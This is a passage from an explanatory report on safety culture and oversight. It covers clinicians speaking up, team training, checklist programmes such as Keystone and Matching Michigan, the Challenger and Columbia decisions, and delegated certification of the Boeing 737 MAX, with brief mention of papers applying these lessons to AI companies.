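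Nembhard and Edmondson thought the physicians in charge might account for this. They measured "leader inclusiveness", meaning words and actions that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. An invitation alone may not be enough, since a nurse who gets a sarcastic reply to one opinion is unlikely to offer another. They used only ratings from nurses and other non-physicians, because physicians might consider themselves inclusive when others did not.

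In units with more inclusive leaders, staff felt safer overall and the gap between physicians and other staff was smaller. Inclusiveness statistically accounted for about 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. Units with more psychological safety also reported more enthusiasm for projects to improve care, while the number of staff per bed made no clear difference. Carnegie Mellon University describes a later study of intensive care teams that also found more psychological safety where leaders were inclusive. Taya Cohen, who teaches organisational behaviour there, says such leaders, for example, ask for input, explain their decisions and admit uncertainty.

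These results don't establish that inclusive leaders cause people to speak up. Staff in the newborn units rated their leaders and their own sense of safety in the same survey, and those who already felt safe may have rated their leaders higher. Fewer than half of the staff invited took part. The study also measured only attitudes and didn't count how often staff raised concerns.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a senior doctor's manner affects what juniors do. *Emotions and team communication in the operating room* (Lee, Woodward-Kron and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial by Katz and colleagues in which 76 trainee anaesthetists were randomly assigned to handle a simulated case with either an impatient, rude surgeon or a courteous one. With the courteous surgeon, 91% performed at the expected level, compared with 64% with the rude one. The assessment covered diagnosis, vigilance,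 communication and teamwork, so it doesn't isolate speaking up, but it did measure behaviour.

### Training the captain as well as the crew

Airlines had worked on the same problem for decades. After they introduced jets in the 1950s, accidents from mechanical failure fell steeply. According to Sexton and colleagues, accumulating accident records showed that most accidents involved breakdowns in how the crew coordinated, communicated and made decisions. Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, points out that air accidents are rare, highly visible and often kill many people, so they lead to exhaustive investigations and public reports. A death in surgery usually involves one patient, who may already have been very ill, and it is much harder to see that a nurse's silence contributed.

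Airlines, which had trained and assessed pilots as individuals, responded by training whole crews together in crew resource management. Junior crew members learn to question decisions that worry them, and captains learn to ask for information and listen to it. The training presents using other people's knowledge and accepting correction as part of being a good captain. Crews also learn to expect errors and catch them early, without punishing whoever made them. According to *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation*, the training became mandatory in American civil aviation in 1998.

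Pilots also learn to admit their limits. Only 26% of the pilots in the 2000 survey thought they performed effectively during critical times even when tired, compared with 70% of consultant surgeons. A pilot who recognizes that fatigue impairs their performance can tell the rest of the crew and ask them to watch for mistakes, which makes it easier for them to speak up.

Sexton and colleagues report that pilots' attitudes changed after training and that these changes matched their behaviour in the cockpit. They also cite research in which highly effective crews used about a third of their communication to discuss threats and errors, while poor crews used about 5%. Better pilots may talk more about what could go wrong, so this doesn't prove that the talking made crews more effective. Airlines also changed how they selected pilots, which makes the effect of the training harder to estimate.

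### Team training in veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, adapted crew resource management for its operating rooms. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) examined what happened to patients. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Coaches then telephoned the hospitals every few months for a year.

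The study covered 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals between 2006 and 2008. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had the training. At the 34 that had not yet had it, deaths fell by 7%, which could have been due to chance.

| | Trained hospitals (74) | Untrained hospitals (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start, adjusted for risk | 17 | 15 |
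| Deaths per 1,000 operations at the end, adjusted for risk | 14 | 14 |
| Change in observed death rate | 18% lower | 7% lower |

Both groups ended with the same rate, and the trained hospitals improved more partly because they started with a worse one. Hospitals often do better the year after a bad one, regardless of what anyone does. Chance could explain some of the improvement, as well as the initial difference.

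The hospitals were not randomly assigned either. Regional directors ranked their preferred training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that trained early may have been the most likely to improve anyway. Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing hospitals with similar earlier death rates, size and complexity. In that comparison, the fall in deaths was about 50% greater with training, although the plausible range was 10% to just over 100%. This method can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as an energetic chief of surgery.

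Deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital spent in the programme. We would expect this if the training worked, but hospitals further into the programme had also had more time to make other improvements. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that surgical complications fell too, but it used data from the same study, so it is not an independent test.

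If the training did save lives, it isn't clear that juniors' willingness to challenge seniors was the reason. The study measured deaths but not how often juniors challenged seniors, and it relied on hospitals' own reports of how often they held briefings. In interviews, only 47% of the trained hospitals said that communication among operating-room staff had improved. The programme also combined several measures, including the checklists, which could have helped on their own.

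Surgical teams' examples suggest how a briefing might help even where the authority gradient stays steep. Some teams discovered before the operation that the patient was taking blood thinners or needed clearance from a heart specialist, and others found they needed more equipment or a different implant. If someone asks about the implant at the briefing, a nurse who knows the right size is missing can answer the question instead of having to interrupt the surgeon during the operation.

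## What happened when hospitals asked doctors to follow shared safety procedures?

Other hospital programmes have been narrower than the veterans' team training, asking every doctor to follow the same few steps for one task.

Much of the evidence concerns central lines, which are narrow tubes that doctors pass into a large vein, with the tip close to the heart, so that staff can give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood the same way. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) estimated that 80,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States got such infections and that up to 28,000 of them died as a result. Doctors already knew how to prevent many of these infections, and most of the steps take little skill. The objection that outsiders don't understand the work therefore has less force here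 than it would against a rule about how to perform surgery.

### The Keystone programme in Michigan

In October 2003, Michigan's hospital association and researchers from Johns Hopkins University launched a safety programme called Keystone and invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join. The 103 units that supplied data held 85% of the state's intensive care beds.

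Each unit began by naming at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work together. These leaders learned about safety through conference calls every other week, coaching and statewide meetings twice a year, and then taught their colleagues. They started with a general programme to improve the unit's safety culture and a daily sheet of goals for each patient's care. After that they turned to central lines, where they asked colleagues to do five things:

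- wash their hands
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and large drapes, while inserting the line
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible
- take out lines that the patient no longer needs

At first, some units lacked the supplies to follow these steps, even if their doctors were willing. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The programme's leaders wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 56 hospitals had it in stock. Units also put everything a doctor would need on a single cart, so that nobody had to go without a drape or fetch one from the storeroom.

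A nurse followed a checklist during the procedure and could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Infection-control staff from outside the intensive care unit counted infections every month. The teams received the number of infections each month and the infection rate each quarter.

The rate is the number of infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The median rate across units fell from 2.7 to 0 within three months and stayed there for the rest of the 18-month study. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4. A median of zero means that at least half the units had no infections in a given quarter, while others still had some. The typical unit had counted only two infections in the three months before it started, so a fall to zero was a small change in its number of infections.

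Nearly half of the units (48 of 103) supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they started it immediately. The results were similar in the 53 units with complete data, so the missing figures probably don't explain the fall in infections. The lack of infection figures from units outside the programme is a more serious weakness. Pronovost and colleagues could not randomly assign units to start, because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own date. They also could not afford to send observers to see whether doctors followed the five steps.

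### Six explanations for the fall

Newspapers and magazines often credited Keystone's success to a simple checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, call this a myth. The group consisted of three social scientists and two of the programme's own leaders, who compared the original plan with what had actually happened. They proposed six mechanisms:

1. Hospitals joined because other hospitals were joining. Forty units signed up at first, others asked to take part as word spread, and staying out became awkward.
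2. Regular contact turned the participants into a community. As many as 500 people attended the residential workshops, which came to include a cocktail hour, and the local teams gradually took over most of the agenda.
3. Staff stopped thinking of infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care. At the workshops they heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw how much infection rates varied between units, which suggested that the worse ones could improve.
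4. The tools changed relationships as well as technique. The checklist made it a nurse's job to watch the doctor, and the strong evidence behind each step made it safer for the nurse to object.
5. Each unit could compare its infection rate with everyone else's. The leaders hid the names of the other units and published nothing, so a poor result caused embarrassment without public shame.
6. The leaders used some compulsion. If a unit sent no data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed they asked the unit to leave. None did.

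Having nurses supervise doctors broke radically with the usual hierarchy. Doctors complained that they might look stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses said they did not want their "heads bitten off". The programme's leaders told nurses to telephone them if a doctor insisted on going ahead without following the steps. No nurse ever called, but several reported that threatening to call had worked very well. Some doctors did call, to complain that the programme was stirring up revolution among the nurses. The leaders replied that they were trying to get patients the best care, and the callers appeared to accept this.

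The programme therefore gave nurses a rule that everyone had agreed to and a powerful person to appeal to, both of which are missing from the polite hints common in intensive care. It also let units design their own checklists as long as they kept the main principles.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues present their explanation as a set of hypotheses. Nobody had studied the units while the programme was running, and the explanation relies heavily on the memories of people who had reason to be proud of it. The researchers also started from a success and looked for its causes, but a failed programme might have had some of the same features, such as a cocktail hour.

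### Matching Michigan

In April 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, began a two-year programme in England called Matching Michigan, to bring infection rates there down to Michigan's. It collected data from 215 units, 196 of them for adults. The mean rate in the adult units fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group that joined to 1.48 across all adult units at the end. Keystone had reached 1.4, so England appeared to have matched Michigan.

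But the units had joined in four groups, one after another, which allowed a comparison that Keystone's design did not. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that units still waiting to join were improving as fast as those already taking part. Each new group started at about the infection rate the previous one had reached after its training.

This makes the programme hard to judge. Suppose half of a country's units join in January and the other half wait until the following year.

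| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | January | December | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that joined in January | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Units still waiting | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both groups, if the programme had never existed | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first row alone suggests that the programme halved infections, but subtracting the fall in the waiting units reduces its apparent effect to zero. This subtraction can hide a real effect, because staff in the waiting units know about the programme and may start improving before their turn comes. If both groups would have reached only 3 without it, as in the last row, the programme prevented one infection per 1,000 catheter-days in both, and the comparison would still give zero. Nobody can observe the last row, so the figures can't show whether the programme was useless or fairly good.

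In England, infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care declined at the same time, although the programme didn't target them. This suggests that hospitals were improving for broader reasons. Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept, however, that the comparison may have underestimated the programme's effect, because units still waiting to join could already be influenced by it.

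The same doubt applies to Keystone, which had no comparison group and so couldn't rule out a general improvement in Michigan. Pronovost and colleagues argued that infections had not fallen nearly as much outside the state. Later studies also give some evidence of a real effect. Deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, though there was no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend. Keystone probably prevented some infections, but we can't credit it with the whole fall from 7.7 to 1.4.

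### Why some English units changed little

During Matching Michigan, researchers visited 17 of the participating adult units and two that had not joined. In one participating unit, staff said the programme had transformed their care. In five it had boosted work already under way, and in 11 it had made little difference. Tarrant and colleagues' account of how staff correct one another comes from the same fieldwork.

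These categories show how much credit staff gave the programme, and they are a poor guide to how safe a unit was. Staff knew and widely used the recommended practices in all 19 units, including the two that did not take part. But staff in only eight of the 17 participating units realised that someone was supposed to use the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, and staff in only two consistently did so.

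Some staff saw Matching Michigan as one more order from the government. Hospitals had been required to report certain bloodstream infections since 2001, inspectors had gained new powers, and by 2009 some hospitals could lose income if they couldn't demonstrate compliance. Many staff had found these earlier policies harsh. The agency put a respected intensive care doctor and a senior nurse in charge of the programme and promised to use the data only for learning, but some staff still suspected that managers would use it to judge or shame them. One consultant said the programme was "dumped on top of us from above" and would have preferred to receive the same measures through a professional society, which suggests that the consultant objected to the source of the measures rather than their content.

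The Department of Health had already made almost all of the measures official policy in 2007, and one consultant thought the only difference was wearing a hat. Some senior doctors resisted the hats and masks because they saw no good evidence for them. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

Such staff had a point, though they may also have been defending their pride. English units started with an infection rate less than half of Michigan's, and in any given month almost two-thirds of them reported no infections. Some units had very little left to improve, but others were wrong to think this was true of them. A few dismissed their own high rates as bad data, and some were reassured by low rates even though they had not counted infections carefully enough to trust the result.

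English organisers had copied most of Keystone's components but not the way it brought people together, as Dixon-Woods and colleagues show by comparing the two programmes:

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Start | All units in one group | Four groups in turn |
| Meetings | Workshops of up to two days every six months | Two training events of up to a day for each group |
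| Conference calls | Throughout | Stopped early after poor attendance |
| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided |
| Starting mean rate | 7.7 | 3.7 (first adult group) |

After the training events, staff from different English units never met again as a group. Most believed that whatever they did locally was normal, and they had little chance to find out otherwise.

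Local history and leadership mattered as well. The transformed unit had tried to improve before and failed, and its staff were shocked to learn how high their infection rate was. A young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses and chose senior nurses as the first observers, because they would feel more confident about interrupting. Consultants had a nurse watch them too, so juniors could see that the rules applied to everyone. According to the staff, infections fell to zero.

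In units where the programme stalled, senior doctors were often not persuaded there was a problem. A nurse described one consultant who loved the programme and six others who refused to use it. Where hospital executives only demanded the monthly numbers, staff went back to ticking boxes, a form of ceremonial compliance.

The government's involvement sometimes helped. Leaders in the units that improved used the programme to ask for money and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. One senior nurse called the programme "merely a hook" for things the unit already wanted to do. An outside mandate may therefore strengthen the position of the professionals who agree with it, even if it annoys most of their profession.

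The researchers saw only what was happening during their visits, and they didn't formally audit anyone's practice or verify the infection rates. One of the four authors had been the programme's senior clinical lead, though this would more likely have made the account kinder than harsher.

Matching Michigan had shown how differently English critical care units detected, diagnosed and reported infections. In 2011 a multidisciplinary collaboration began building a standard national system for recording these infections, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, which covers the system's results from 2017 to 2023.

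### Peer pressure needs someone in charge

A British project on lung cancer suggests that it isn't enough for governments to leave doctors to organise themselves, although one might conclude from England that they should. Aveling, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, compared the project with Keystone as two examples of a "clinical community". In a clinical community, people from different hospitals and professions work towards shared goals, while a small central team organises them and keeps them on course.

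The lung cancer project put 30 hospital teams into pairs. Paired teams visited each other, watched each other's meetings and discussed where care was weak. Each team then chose its own problem to work on and wrote its own plan. This gave doctors who dislike outside rules little to object to, because the reviewers were peers and the local team made the decisions.

The visits were good at finding weaknesses, but the follow-up was inconsistent. The central team had to keep asking people for their plans, and only 18 of the 30 teams sent back local data on whether the plans had worked. Online events drew between one and five participants. On most measures in a national audit, the 30 teams improved no more than a randomly chosen comparison group. The exception was the share of patients receiving active treatment for their cancer, which rose by 5.2% in the project and 1.2% in the comparison group.

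Keystone's leaders had been much firmer. Before a unit could join, its hospital's chief executive had to promise staff time and a cart stocked with supplies, and the unit had to agree to submit data. As Aveling and colleagues describe it, teams could change how they carried out the five practices but not the practices themselves.

Central control also made peer pressure more effective. Because every Keystone unit counted the same infections in the same way, a unit with a high rate could see that others were doing better. The lung cancer teams worked on different problems and measured different things, so a team that fell behind had nobody to compare itself with. Keystone's participants also began to support one another directly, while most lung cancer teams kept depending on the central team.

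The lung cancer project's gentleness was not solely to blame for its results. Inserting a central line is a short task within one unit, and good evidence shows how to do it safely. Lung cancer care involves many departments, and often nobody knew which change would improve a given outcome. The organisers could not have imposed a standard solution because they didn't have one. For such problems, Aveling and colleagues suggest letting teams choose from a fixed set of options with common measurements.

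Their comparison covers only two programmes, and most of what they knew about Keystone came from its leaders. But Matching Michigan fits the pattern. It had standard practices and central direction but very little contact between units, and any effect of its own was also hard to show.

### Did the surgical checklist fail?

Surgeons' experience with checklists has been more controversial. In 2007 and 2008, hospitals in eight cities, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist sponsored by the World Health Organization. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after its introduction. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a newsletter from the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions.

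By the time the study's results appeared, four countries had already set up programmes to put the checklist in every operating room, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). The surgeon Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said that hospitals should adopt it without delay. But the study, like Keystone, compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from the effects of anything else that changed.

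Ontario then made the checklist mandatory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before and after each one adopted it. Each period included more than 100,000 procedures. Before the checklist, 0.71% of patients died in hospital or within 30 days. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports no difference in risk-adjusted deaths afterwards. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Rates of readmission and emergency visits didn't improve either, nor did the death rate among high-risk groups such as the elderly.

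Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die than those in the eight-city study, so there was less room for improvement. The Ontario study was still big enough to detect a large benefit, though it could have missed a small one. If the checklist had cut deaths by nearly half, as in the eight cities, Ontario would have had over 300 fewer deaths among its first 100,000 operations.

Defenders of the checklist replied that Ontario's hospitals had not really used it. Lucian Leape, one of the reformers who had blamed the medical ethos for slow progress on safety, wrote an editorial to accompany the study. Some hospitals had reported 100% compliance, and the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reflects doubts about those reports. A surgical team can tick every box without anyone listening, and a hospital that must report compliance has a good reason to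 count ticked boxes as compliance.

Improper use of the checklist is a plausible reason for the disappointing results, given how few English intensive care units used theirs as intended, but it can't be the full explanation. The eight hospitals in the original study had not followed every item either, and their results still improved. And if every disappointing result is taken as evidence that staff didn't use the checklist properly, no result could count against it. To settle the question, someone from outside the hospital would have to observe how teams use the checklist and compare that with their patients' outcomes.

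Differences in checklist use between countries provide only weak evidence of whether checklists reduce deaths. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, summarises a European study in which the share of patients whose teams used a checklist ranged from 0% to 99.6% across countries. Patients were less likely to die where teams used one, even after adjustment for their risks. But well-run hospitals may both use checklists and have fewer deaths for other reasons.

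Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ontario's researchers looked at only the first three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, while the veterans' hospitals had a year of coaching and Keystone's units spent months on training and data collection. The eight-city result might depend on similar effort by hospitals that had volunteered to test the checklist. If so, it would be much easier for a ministry to make hospitals fill in the checklist than to get the same benefit from it.

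## What happens to engineers' safety judgements inside large organisations?

Most engineers work for an employer who decides what to build, how much to spend and when to deliver it. A hospital consultant can ignore a manager's guideline and carry on treating patients, but an engineer who thinks a rocket is unsafe can usually only advise against launching it. That advice passes through managers with a budget and a schedule to meet.

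In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) writes that engineering education prepares people to work in large organisations. Engineers learn to trade safety against cost, to settle for a design that is good enough, and to trust numbers more than intuition. They also learn to work in hierarchies, where they associate safety with following rules. Unlike the doctors Waring interviewed, many engineers take it for granted that managers will judge their work.

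Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which the American space agency NASA launched in January 1986 after engineers had advised against it.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each one from stacked steel cases and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. The second ring was a backup. If hot gas got past both, it could destroy the shuttle.

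In a 1977 test, pressure made a joint open slightly when the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol didn't think this would cause serious problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos of protest, which a more senior engineer signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found no reply to either.

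The shuttle first flew in 1981, and on its second flight hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings, so any burn was a departure from the design. But the shuttle had come back safely, and NASA and Thiokol began to work out how much burning a ring could survive. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the commission that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches cut away, more than twice the worst damage seen in that type of joint. A member of the commission's staff pointed out that a much thinner margin had been accepted in earlier reviews, when burns of up to 0.090 inches were predicted in rings that were expected to seal with up to 0.095 inches lost.

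By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint opened, but the flights continued. In July 1985, after a primary seal failed in another joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials in charge of the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

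Thiokol had set up a team to fix the seals, but it got little help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with it, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later said this entry was a mistake.

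### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past seals in both boosters and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder, harder rubber would be too slow to seal the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of those who knew the seals best, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

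That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the forecast by telephone. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from their testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. He was widely quoted as asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and testified that he might have used some of those words as part of a longer argument.

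Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he couldn't put a number on the danger. He said he had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the rubber.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch. When they told NASA, one of its managers asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

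Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Uncertainty about the cold, normally a reason to wait, had become a reason to go ahead.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the flights without damage:

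| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Nobody on the call had combined the figures this way.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Four of the most senior officials responsible for the flight testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have waited for warmer weather if he had known about them.

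### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised managers at Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems themselves instead of reporting them. Many people drew the harsher conclusion that NASA's managers had broken safety rules and knowingly taken a risk to keep to the schedule. This motive was plausible because NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, so it needed to fly often.

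Vaughan rejected this explanation after reconstructing nine years of decisions about the boosters, partly from an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She agreed that schedule pressure mattered, but found that the actions the commission had regarded as violations had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct.

She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. At NASA, engineers and managers did this together. Most flights came back with undamaged seals. When a seal was damaged, the team looked for a cause peculiar to that flight, fixed it and recommended flying again. The next few flights were usually fine, which made the fix look successful. Each decision seemed reasonable and made the next burn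 a little easier to accept.

The team completed every review that NASA required, which made it more confident that its conclusions were right. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so the people reviewing a launch relied on each team's account of its own equipment and were badly placed to correct it. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's size and division of labour concealed the problem even though nobody was trying to hide it.

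The engineers' behaviour before 1986 supports Vaughan's account. Boisjoly testified that some test results had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. If managers had been gambling against their engineers' advice for years, we would expect the engineers to have opposed earlier launches, but Vaughan says their recommendation against launching Challenger was unprecedented. She also reports that all but one left the call that night expecting more damage to the seals, but not a catastrophe.

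Her theory explains those years better than it explains the last night. By then the engineers closest to the problem no longer thought the risk was normal, and they had told the managers so. Even if the managers followed every rule, that doesn't show what they believed, because people can take reckless risks without breaking rules. How clear the rules were is also disputed. Mulloy testified that he had no duty to tell the head of the shuttle programme about a problem that his own level had resolved, but the head of the programme said its requirements called for critical problems to be reported to him. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol suggests that he took its advice seriously, although he had just helped to pressure Thiokol to change it.

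*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the commission believed that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account rules out that they knew, but not that they should have known. The threat of punishment might deter a manager who knows that a launch is a gamble, but it will do little to stop one who sincerely thinks the risk is acceptable. Vaughan therefore wanted regulators to pay more attention to how organisations shape their members' judgement.

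### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing the crew. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had come to think of these strikes as a maintenance problem.

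While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage caused by a piece of foam. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. They estimated the damage with a computer model designed for objects about one four-hundredth the size of the foam. Their 40-minute briefing was cut to a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting. Safety staff were present at these discussions but said very little, although NASA assured the accident investigation board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble.

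The board's explanation of the accident agrees with Vaughan's theory, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* says that Vaughan largely wrote one of the chapters giving that explanation, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The refused pictures and the shortened briefing are facts that don't depend on the theory.

After the Challenger disaster, the presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains that NASA set up the office but never gave it that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Federal auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place in 2003.

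The board concluded that the people responsible for the schedule should not also decide which safety requirements they could set aside. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would:

- set the technical standards for the shuttle
- be the only people able to waive them
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- check for themselves that a shuttle was ready to launch

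NASA's headquarters would fund the group directly, and the group would not be responsible for costs or deadlines. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted the board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times.

Such a group would be independent of the shuttle programme but still part of NASA, so its oversight would be only partly external. It would be closer to peer oversight, because it would leave safety decisions with engineers.

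The board modelled the idea partly on the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated reactors for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations because of their good records, and didn't report whether less successful ones had been organised in the same way. Military and commercial launches may also differ in other ways, such as the age of the rockets, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

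### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

Aircraft manufacturers also have to satisfy a government regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline in the United States can fly it. The FAA authorises the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the detailed checking on its behalf. It would need far more engineers to do all of this work itself, and the engineers who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company designing it.

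Delegation gives the regulator access to this expertise, but the inspectors who act for the FAA are paid by the manufacturer, which wants its aircraft approved on time. An inspector who asks for another month of tests may delay the employer's most important product.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing came under pressure when its rival Airbus announced a new version of the A320. Boeing decided to modify its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and airlines would not need to retrain their pilots in simulators.

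The modified aircraft had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. At first, MCAS was a minor system meant for the rare occasions when the nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. The pilots couldn't override it in time, and both aircraft crashed.

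Boeing employees acting for the FAA had carried out much of the safety analysis and certification of the 737 MAX. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to the software. The company argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways. NASA had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle's boosters, when safe flights in warmer weather gave people confidence about launching in the cold.

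The FAA would not necessarily solve the problem by employing all the inspectors itself. A congressional investigation found that when the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the certification, FAA managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the regulator to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. This is a form of capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. An engineer employed by the regulator can therefore end up in much the same position as one at Thiokol, working under a manager who has reasons to give approval.

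Both papers briefly retell the Boeing case to draw lessons for AI, and Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already drifting in the same way. The case of one aircraft can show how delegation fails, but not how often. Neither paper compares delegated certification with certification done entirely by the regulator, which might be slower and miss different faults.

### Warnings that never become objections

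The engineers in these cases mostly wanted someone with authority to listen to them, whereas doctors often resisted oversight because they didn't want outsiders to judge their work. Some engineers were overruled, while others never raised their concerns in a form that required a response.

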